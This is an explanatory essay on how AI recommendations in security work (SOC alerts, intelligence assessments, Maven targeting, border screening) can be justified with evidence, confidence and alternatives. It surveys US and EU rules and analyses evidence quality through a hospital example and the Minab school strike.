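# Explaining AI recommendations in high-impact security decisions: evidence, confidence scores and alternatives

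## What is an AI recommendation in a security decision, and why would anyone need its reasons?

An AI recommendation is a system's proposal that a person take or refrain from a particular action, or accept a particular judgement. Security organisations now receive many such proposals. Software may recommend that an analyst disconnect a server from the network, that a border officer treat two photographs as the same man, or that a commander consider a vehicle as a target. A person with authority, not the software, makes the decision. These decisions are high-impact in the ordinary sense that someone can lose money, liberty or life because of a mistake, though some governments also define the term in law.

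The person who approves or rejects an AI recommendation usually cannot repeat the system's work. Her organisation bought the system so that she would not have to watch the drone footage or read the log files herself. She therefore has to judge a conclusion without having seen the evidence behind it, and designers attach reasons to the output in the hope of helping her do so.

### Four settings

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) groups the AI tools for this work by four tasks: suppressing alerts that are probably harmless, ranking the rest, combining related alerts into an account of one attack, and summarising an incident and drafting a response. Large language models (LLMs), which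 are trained on text and produce text, do the last task. Junior analysts make the first decision and pass suspicious cases to senior colleagues. They can usually spare a few minutes for each alert, and nearly all are harmless. In one large SOC cited in the paper, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Missing a real attack is expensive. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $4.88 million in 2024.

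Decisions based on an intelligence assessment are slower. The assessment is a judgement about the world, and an official or commander who had no part in producing it decides what to do about it, normally over days or weeks but within hours in a crisis. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the US military drew on social media posts to gauge whether people in parts of Ukraine were losing the will to fight. This helped it decide where American support, and Ukraine's limited troops and munitions, would do most good. An error in an assessment carries over into every plan based on it. Manson gives the example of Afghanistan before the American withdrawal, where the US badly misjudged the will to fight. She also says Washington correctly judged that Russia would invade Ukraine but had great difficulty convincing its European allies.

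Target nomination means proposing that a commander consider a particular object or person for attack. The US military does this with the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the screen. Image-recognition models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark each with a yellow box. When the user selects one, the software ranks the weapons within reach, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander has minutes to decide, or much less if the target is moving, and a mistake can kill civilians or friendly troops. A box can also carry very little information. Manson recalled on Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft at one early stage cut its labels to two, people and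 vehicles. The laws of war require attackers to tell a fighter from a child, and the label "person" does not help them do that. The algorithms have improved since.

Screening at borders and airports is the quickest of these jobs. A face-matching gate compares a traveller with the passport photograph and returns a match or no match, while a watchlist search returns a ranked set of possible matches. A baggage scanner draws a box around a suspicious shape. An officer or screener then has seconds, with a queue waiting, to let the person through or stop them. A wrong "clear" may let a weapon onto an aircraft, and an innocent traveller who is stopped faces a search, a missed flight or time in detention. Because innocent travellers vastly outnumber dangerous ones, most of the people the system stops may be innocent.

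### A server in a hospital

Suppose a hospital has its own security operations center (SOC). At 2:50 a.m., a detection system flags a server that holds medication orders. An administrator's account has logged in from an address it has never used and has begun copying files. The system recommends isolating the server, which means cutting it off from the network. It gives "suspected stolen credentials" as the reason and attaches a confidence score of 80%, a number meant to show how certain its assessment is.

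Isolation stops an intruder if one is using the account, but if the administrator is on call and working from his sister's flat, it needlessly leaves the night nurses without medication orders. The analyst on duty also has options that the system did not list, such as disabling the account and leaving the server running, ringing the administrator, or watching for ten more minutes.

An *explanation* is information about why the system produced its output. In this case, the unfamiliar address and the late hour pushed the score over the alert threshold. A *justification* is a set of grounds on which a person could reasonably accept the recommendation, whether or not those grounds caused it. The two often overlap, but either can exist without the other. Suppose the analyst calls the administrator, who has not used a computer since supper. That is an excellent justification for acting against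 the account, but it played no part in the system's output. Or suppose the score was high because the hospital installed the server on Tuesday, so every night-time login to it looks unusual. That is a true explanation, but it provides almost no grounds for isolation. It is still useful because it gives the analyst a good reason to reject the recommendation.

*Overreliance* means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The analyst over-relies if she isolates the server when the administrator is just working from his sister's flat, and under-relies if she leaves it connected while a thief copies the files. Neither term implies carelessness, since a careful person can check a bad recommendation and still be fooled. Either fault is easy to eliminate on its own; an analyst can avoid overreliance, for example, by rejecting every recommendation.

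### What the analyst adds

Suppose the system recommends isolation a hundred times, and is right in ninety of those cases. Five analysts handle the same hundred recommendations in different ways:

| What the analyst does | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
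| Accepts half, at random | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Catches 6 errors, rejects 3 sound recommendations | 87 | 6 | 93 |
| Catches 6 errors, rejects 10 sound recommendations | 80 | 6 | 86 |

An analyst who accepts every recommendation scores the same as the system would alone, so the hospital could connect the system directly to the network switch and save her salary. If she rejects every recommendation, the hospital could turn the system off without changing the outcome. In both cases, the decision doesn't depend on anything she noticed about the case.

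Her contribution is the number of errors she catches minus the number of sound recommendations she throws away. That can be negative. The last analyst in the table catches as many errors as the one above her, and the hospital would still make more correct decisions without her. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a needless isolation does three times the harm of a missed intruder, she becomes worth having again: her 4 needless isolations and 10 missed intruders weigh 22, against 30 for accepting everything.)

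For her review to improve decisions, she has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice, and much more often when most of the advice is right. If she gets only an instruction to isolate, she has to judge it by her general opinion of the system, which is the same for every case. If she also gets a reason, she can compare it with information the system lacks, such as who is on call tonight. This is the basic argument for giving reasons. It explains how they could help, but experiments have to test whether they do.

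### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson's reporting on Maven is the best public account of how people approve AI recommendations in large numbers. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to run image recognition over drone footage, and the Maven Smart System grew out of it. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her 2026 book, Manson cites an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and mapping for the US government. According to the official, the US could once hit fewer than a hundred targets a day, image recognition raised that to a thousand, and adding LLMs raised it to five thousand. These figures come from one person and describe capacity, not strikes carried out. US forces did hit about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, with Maven's help according to CSIS. In October 2026,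 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but changed his mind. He was soon clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. Manson says the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

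This is a secondhand account of one man's experience, and it does not include how many of the targets were wrong. He may have clicked quickly because he had learned that nearly all of them were sound. But a long run of acceptances looks the same whether he examined every target or none. The difference would show only when a bad target came up, and he would have had very little on the screen to help him catch it. A person's approval is therefore a check only if that person would have refused a bad recommendation.

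Time matters as well as information. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. This is a target, not a measured rate, and it exaggerates the pressure on any one person. If twenty soldiers share the work, as in the article's exercises, each has 72 seconds per decision. That is long enough to look at an image and read a sentence or two, but probably too short to find a second source.

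Fewer people may also now be involved before a decision reaches the final approver. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing the human at three of those points and leaving a human only to supervise at another. The commander still made the final decision to strike, but an error that someone might once have noticed earlier in the process could now reach him uncaught.

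CSIS takes a more favourable view. Its analysts argue that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, because users can validate the AI's labels inside the same interface. This is plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, says that his people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that gathers the data could leave far more time for thought, depending on how commanders use the time saved. CSIS's evidence is about output. In exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had drawn on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That is a large gain in productivity, but the evidence does not include a count of wrong approvals, so the claim about judgement is hard to assess.

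People have failed to get value from Maven by giving up on it too soon, as well as by accepting its output too readily. When the project took its first algorithms to a base in Somalia, Manson told Hendrix, the markings flickered over the video and picked out everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. After adjustments and some coaxing, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had seen.

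SOC analysts have similar habits. Ndichu and colleagues write that analysts facing a steady stream of mostly worthless alerts skim them by severity, silence whole categories and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. These habits can let a capable attacker go unnoticed.

### Who reads the reasons

At least three people might want to know the reasons for taking the hospital's server offline. The analyst wants to know them at ten to three, while she can still decide whether to do it. An auditor wants to know them weeks later and has time to read everything. The person affected, perhaps a patient whose dose came late or the administrator who was locked out, wants to know what happened and how to complain.

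An auditor needs a complete record of what the system produced and what the analyst saw and did. Some of the people Manson interviewed consider this a strength of Maven, because every piece of data in it carries a tag that an investigator can follow. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the inquiry into a US strike on an Iranian school would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. The person affected by a decision needs far less detail, but enough to contest it, in plain words. Security agencies often resist giving even that, because explaining exactly what set off a scanner would also help smugglers.

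An analyst with two minutes to decide cannot use the full log that satisfies an auditor. Where their needs conflict, the analyst's come first here, because she is the only one of the three who can still prevent the mistake, and she will have to answer for it. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says it is not enough to be assured that a human will always decide. She asks whether the human had enough time, and whether he would doubt the machine or himself first.

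## What do laws, directives and official guidance require?

Few official texts give the analyst on duty a right to see the reasons for an AI recommendation. Most make someone responsible for the decision, require tests of the system, or let the person affected ask questions afterwards. The most demanding American standard for explaining judgements dates from 2007 and applies to judgements made by people.

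### The standard for human analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its rules for written assessments are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), revised in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The rules stem from a law that Congress passed after the agencies' faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, as McMahon recounts in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). Together, the directive's nine tradecraft standards cover evidence, confidence and alternatives.

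Analysts must describe the quality of their sources: how complete and how old the information is, whether someone may be deceiving them, and what access, motive or bias a source has. They must distinguish the information from their own assumptions and conclusions. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

ICD 203 requires analysts to indicate how likely an event is and, separately, how well founded their judgement is. It assigns percentage ranges to terms for likelihood, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. Analysts must also explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, identify developments that would raise or lower it.

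Under ICD 203, analysts must identify and assess other plausible hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is large or an improbable event would do great harm. These hypotheses are alternative explanations of the facts, not alternative actions. In the hospital case, "the administrator is working from his sister's flat" would count, but "disable the account and leave the server running" would not. ICD 203 has no rule for comparing actions, and ODNI explains on its website that the intelligence agencies do not make policy recommendations. A system that recommends isolating a server therefore goes further than the analysts for whom ODNI wrote the standards.

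Directive 206, on sourcing, requires analysts to cite each source so that a reader can trace it, and to add a descriptor covering anything that affects its quality. ICD 203 also strongly encourages a source summary statement, in which analysts assess the sources as a whole and identify the ones that matter most to the main judgements. A reader with little time will probably find that statement more useful than a long list of endnotes.

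The hospital's alert would fall well short of these rules. It gives a conclusion, "Suspected stolen credentials", without the evidence for it, states no basis for the 80%, and offers no innocent explanation for the login. An alert can't be as long as an intelligence assessment, and ICD 203 allows for that by having analysts apply the standards in a way that suits the product's purpose and timetable.

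McMahon, a US intelligence analyst who wrote his paper on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what a text-generating AI tool would have to do for its user to meet two of the nine standards. For the standard on separating information from judgement, the tool would have to cite its documents, mark the words it took from them, and characterise the facts only if the analyst wanted it to. In his example, a surveillance report describes a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. If the tool reports only that he drove "evasively", the analyst receives a judgement where she expected a fact. The tool may offer that reading, but it should also list the manoeuvres and cite a source for the idea that they are signs of counter-surveillance. For the standard on alternatives, the tool would have to produce a plausible rival hypothesis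 and show why it is weaker.

McMahon argues that ODNI should update ICD 203, which does not explicitly address technology. Two passages could be read broadly to cover AI. The duty to describe "methodologies" might require an analyst to disclose that she used a tool, and the duty of objectivity might extend to the tool's biases as well as her own. But she can't disclose a tool she doesn't know about, such as software that may have sorted the data before it reached her. His amendment would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

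The amendment would ensure that analysts give a justification, but they might not reach it independently of the tool. An analyst who has accepted a tool's conclusion can often find reasonable grounds for it afterwards and sincerely believe she reached it alone. McMahon acknowledges this risk and cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. His requirements for the tool look more useful than the amendment because a supervisor could check whether the citations are there. They are still theoretical, since he recommends an experiment but does not report one.

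### What the American national security agencies must do

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It rescinds NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum on the same subject, and its associated guidance.

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure their AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and they can monitor and correct what a controllable system does. The memorandum does not mention explainability.

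All four are properties of the whole system. A model that finds vehicles in drone footage could have them all and still give its user a yellow box with no reasons. There is a decent case for these priorities, since a commander with three minutes may be safer with a thoroughly tested system than with a paragraph of reasons that may not be accurate. Two former officials assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the standard precise. He writes that in practice it means a system that is secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs, and easy to cut off when it goes wrong. However, tests give the analyst only an overall error rate, which does not help her with the case in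 front of her.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change because both presidents' memoranda hold human commanders accountable. He is probably right about accountability. But NSM-25 also had a companion framework with minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI in national security, and Trump's memorandum withdrew the associated guidance before a replacement was ready. It gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy, which should follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. It also ordered a training curriculum that includes the capabilities and limitations of current AI. The training should help operators understand AI in general, but not why a system flagged a particular vehicle.

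An older Department of Defense rule, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". As worded, this requires that some staff, who could be engineers, can explain the technology, but not necessarily that the weapon gives reasons to the person operating it.

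A separate clause requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by making clear which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator could have all this information without knowing why the weapon had classified a lorry as a missile launcher. However, the clause's stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, and a generous reading could include the reasons for the system's classification.

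Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It is arguable whether the directive covers the Maven Smart System, which finds and ranks targets but does not fire on them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. There is already no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

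NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year after that. By early December there were no public reports of a new version, though the department may have issued one without announcing it. It is even less clear what happened to the governance policy, which was due on the same day. Until a new text is published, the 2023 wording is the best available guide to what operators of these weapons should be able to understand.

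The Pentagon has certainly changed other rules without announcing it. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, which covers how the armed forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished text and reported on it in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, carried by The Straits Times. The doctrine describes current practice as humans initiating actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It also suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

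If AI begins to initiate actions, the need for reasons will become more urgent. A person who has to approve a strike can delay it by doing nothing, but a person who only monitors has to notice a problem and step in before the weapon arrives, so a reason that takes a minute to read may be useless. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement describes the department's present position, while the doctrine's new chapter is about the future, so both can be true.

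A small survey suggests that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow non-binding guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. A 2021 memo had set out six tenets of responsible AI for such work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps. The tenets also concern oversight and testing more than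 explanation, but a project team that gives low priority to monitoring is unlikely to explain each output unless required to.

### The legal meaning of "high-impact"

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for the federal government, defined "high-impact" AI for American civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For example, a face search against a watchlist is high-impact if an officer detains a traveller mainly because of the match. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, but it covers much of a border agency's work.

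The phrase "principal basis" creates a difficulty because an agency could argue that the officer's own judgement was the principal basis and that the software only assisted. That argument is weak if officers accept nearly every match, but someone would have to collect the figures to show that they do.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, and monitor it in use. They must also train its operators, maintain adequate human oversight, and seek the views of users and the public. People harmed by a decision should have access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

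These practices do not include giving reasons for each output. Because an official can hardly reconsider a match without looking at what produced it, the right to a review may still bring out some reasons, but only after the traveller has missed his flight.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act is much more explicit about explanation, but it excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which rules out target nomination and most intelligence analysis. Elsewhere, its main duties apply to high-risk systems. At an airport, these include a watchlist search that identifies people at the border, but not a gate that only checks whether a traveller matches his own passport. Baggage scanners fall under aviation-security law, where rule-makers need only take the AI Act's requirements into account.

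The hospital's alerting tool is very probably not high-risk either, because the entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components, and the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The articles below would then not help the analyst at ten to three.

Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and the words "where applicable" give makers of opaque systems some leeway. The accuracy figure is an average over many tests, and the article does not require a confidence score for an individual traveller.

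Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. The article has no matching provision on underreliance, so an officer who rejected every match could satisfy it. For systems that identify people at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person might catch an error the first one missed. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control, where a false match can lead to detention, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

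Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It does not cover systems in the critical-infrastructure category, and other laws can restrict it.

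The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

In Case C-817/19, decided in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a directive under which airlines send passengers' booking details to police units. The units compare these details with databases and with pre-determined criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. The Court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that, because such technology is opaque, it may be impossible to understand why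 a program produced a match, which could deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court.

The scope of the ban is debatable. It might not cover a model that engineers train once, review and then freeze, because that model does not change its own criteria. But a frozen model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and the Court's worry about remedies would apply equally to both.

The judgment also requires a member of the police unit to review each match individually, against clear and objective criteria, before passing it on. The Court saw that this was necessary because human review in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five out of every six people identified by the automated processing were false matches. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must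 be able to do so too, except where state security is at stake.

In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the check had worked. The Court held that the EU's data protection regulation entitles a person in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither an algorithm nor a complete description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

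Of all these texts, the ruling comes closest to describing a usable explanation, and an officer at a watchlist terminal could use one like it. However, the regulation exempts national security and leaves criminal policing to a separate directive. The right also covers only automated decisions, so an agency might claim that a human made the decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a score as an automated decision in itself where the lender drew heavily on it.

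### Industrial plants and the British armed forces

In December 2025, American and Australian cyber agencies, with partners in several other countries, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. The guidance treats a lack of explainability as a practical risk, because an engineer who cannot tell why a model raised an alarm will struggle to find the fault. It recommends that people stay in charge of important decisions and advises against leaving safety decisions to LLMs. Although the guidance is voluntary, it is more relevant to a control-room operator than NSPM-11.

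The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive that binds its staff, in November 2024. The directive puts into effect a principle that relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, with the means of understanding built into the design. Because the principle covers outputs, it applies to individual recommendations as well as the systems that make them. Each project decides how much understanding is enough to meet the word "appropriately".

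In the table, "evidence" means the grounds for a particular output or judgement, and "confidence" means a statement of how sure it is.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who should receive the explanation | Evidence, confidence or alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203, with ICD 206 | Yes, on US intelligence agencies | Readers of an assessment | All three; the alternatives are rival hypotheses |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, on US national security agencies | No one | None |
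| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, within the Pentagon | "Relevant personnel"; operators must understand the interface | Transparent data sources; no confidence or alternatives |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026), as The Straits Times reports it | Official doctrine, unpublished | No one, as far as is known | Suggests AI could corroborate evidence |
| OMB M-25-21 | Yes, on US agencies outside national security systems | No one directly; people affected can seek review | None for individual outputs |
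| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The organisation using the system and its human overseers | Help with interpreting outputs; overall accuracy; no alternatives |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk uses | The person affected | Main elements of the decision |
| Case C-817/19 | Yes | The court and, with exceptions, the passenger | Evidence |
| Case C-203/22 | Yes | The person affected | Use of personal data; possibly how other data would change the result |
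| Joint guidance on operational technology | No | Operators and engineers | Favours explainable systems; no set content |
| JSP 936 | Yes, within the UK Ministry of Defence | "Relevant" people | Understanding of outputs; no set content |

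## What must a system show for its recommendation to count as justified?

Directive 203 gives the best official list of what a reader needs to judge a conclusion. Even a short on-screen alert can contain the same basic parts.

### The parts of a justification

A justification begins with a claim, which the reader is supposed to believe. Observations are the facts that support the claim, and an inference is the reason those facts bear on it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated these three in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He called the inference a "warrant" and noted that people usually leave it unstated. An analyst also needs to know the assumptions behind the argument, the evidence against it, and what nobody has checked. Software makers have less reason to display these because they make a product's recommendations look uncertain.

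The hospital's alert reads, in full: "Isolate the server. Suspected stolen credentials. 80%." The table compares it with a version in which every part is filled in with invented details.

| Part | Bare justification | Full justification |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Suspected stolen credentials | Someone other than the administrator is using his account to copy medication orders |
| Observations | None | At 2:41 the account logged in from an address that appears nowhere in 14 months of records (login log). Since 2:44 it has copied 2,300 files (file log) |
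| Inference | None | Thieves nearly always log in from a new address and the administrator rarely does. He has never copied more than 50 files at once |
| Assumptions | None | The login records are complete, and the hospital has no backup planned for tonight |
| Evidence against | None | The user entered the code that the hospital sent to the administrator's phone, which a thief would usually lack |
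| Not checked | None | Nobody has rung the administrator. The system cannot see the on-call rota |

The full version takes about half a minute to read, which an analyst with two minutes can just about spare. The bare version gives her nothing to disagree with, but she may realise from the full one that there is indeed a backup tonight, or that the administrator is on call. The last row is probably the most useful, because it points her to a one-minute phone call that could settle the matter.

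The row of contrary evidence belongs in the explanation because it shows the weaknesses in the system's case. Without it, a reader cannot tell a strong case from a weak one whose objections have been left out.

Even the full version supports only the claim that someone has stolen the account. Isolating the server needs further justification, since disabling the account might stop the intruder without cutting nurses off from medication orders. The decision to isolate also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a needless isolation does three times the harm of a missed intruder, the analyst should isolate only when the chance of an intruder is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the expected harm is the same either way (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3).

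A recommendation is justified when the evidence for it makes the underlying claim probable enough to warrant the proposed action. How much the evidence raises that probability depends on its quality, especially where it came from, how well it distinguishes the claim from alternatives, whether its sources are independent of each other, and whether it is current.

### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence came from, when, and what steps it went through. The words "login log" in the table are a minimal example, because they let the analyst check the evidence in the log.

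A near-disaster in spring 2026 suggests what can happen when a reader loses sight of those steps. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, Thorne relays a CNN investigation into an American special operations analyst who asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on public and classified material and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the assessment into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when an official looked more closely and found the error.

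People who receive a standard report reasonably assume that an analyst has read the intelligence and reached a view. Here the central claim was a chatbot's guess, and the second use of AI formatted it as a finished judgement. A line such as "a chatbot identified the cargo; no analyst has confirmed it" would have shown officials what to check first. The error came to light only because one person was curious at the right moment.

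### Diagnosticity

The diagnosticity of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose 90% of thieves log in from an unfamiliar address, while the administrator does so on 10% of the nights he works. An unfamiliar address is then nine times as likely if the user is a thief. If thieves and on-call administrators are equally likely to log in before dawn, the 2:41 a.m. login time has a diagnosticity of one and should not change the analyst's assessment, however suspicious it looks.

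The ratio depends on the rival explanation. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, points out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness he has. Similarly, the unfamiliar address is strong evidence against the administrator being at his usual desk but almost no evidence against his being at his sister's flat, where his address would also be unfamiliar. The phone call is much more diagnostic, because the administrator will say he is logged in if he is at his sister's and that he isn't if a thief is using his account.

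A system can list ten true observations and still give the analyst very little basis for judging its recommendation. She also needs to know how often each observation occurs in innocent cases, and alerts seldom include that.

### Independence

Diagnosticity also determines how pieces of evidence combine. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance of being true. An analyst then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13, about 31%. A second independent report of the same quality raises the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%, and a third raises them to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

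Now suppose that the second and third reports are copies of the first. They contain no new information, so the odds stay at 4 to 9 and the probability at 31%. An analyst who treats the copies as separate reports will put the probability at 88%. If her threshold for isolating the server is 75%, she will isolate it when she should have left it running.

Two reports are independent in the sense that matters here if, once someone knows whether the claim is true, reading one report doesn't help them guess what the other contains. Good reports will often agree because both are right, and they can still be independent. The concern is that they might share a cause of error. Many real reports are only partly independent. If the second and third reports share some of their material with the first, each might multiply the odds by only 1.5, which would bring the odds to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%.

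At the hospital, three alerts might appear within a minute: one from the login monitor, one from software that profiles users' habits, and one from an LLM that summarises incidents. All three might depend on a single line in the login log. In that case they would not corroborate one another, and an error in that line would make them all wrong. The analyst can judge whether the alerts are independent only if the system shows the provenance of each one.

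### Currency and the Minab school strike

Currency is whether the evidence still describes the world. It depends on how old the evidence is and how fast its subject changes. A photograph of a runway may stay accurate for decades, and one of a parked missile launcher for only an hour. If one building in twenty changes its use each year, after ten years only about 60% of buildings still have the use on file.

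On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other counts range from 168 to nearly 200 dead.

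By late September the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Most of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's reporting and other outlets summarised it, so the many articles are nearly a single source.

The physical changes were old and easy to see. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images that anyone could buy showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

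The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the inquiry, that an American intelligence analyst noticed this and wrote remarks about the site in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database for developing targets, and the remarks never reached a commander. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

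MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The military knew that its target data could be out of date, because some of its data for Syria in the mid-2010s had turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, officials needed more than a year to update the data on critical targets there.

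The Los Angeles Times also cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials were using imagery seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall and the pitch were already there. If so, the military might have spotted them without a new photograph by re-examining the old one, depending on how clear it was. The most outdated item was the label "naval facility". A database label doesn't show its age, so displaying the date it was last confirmed would have been a simple warning.

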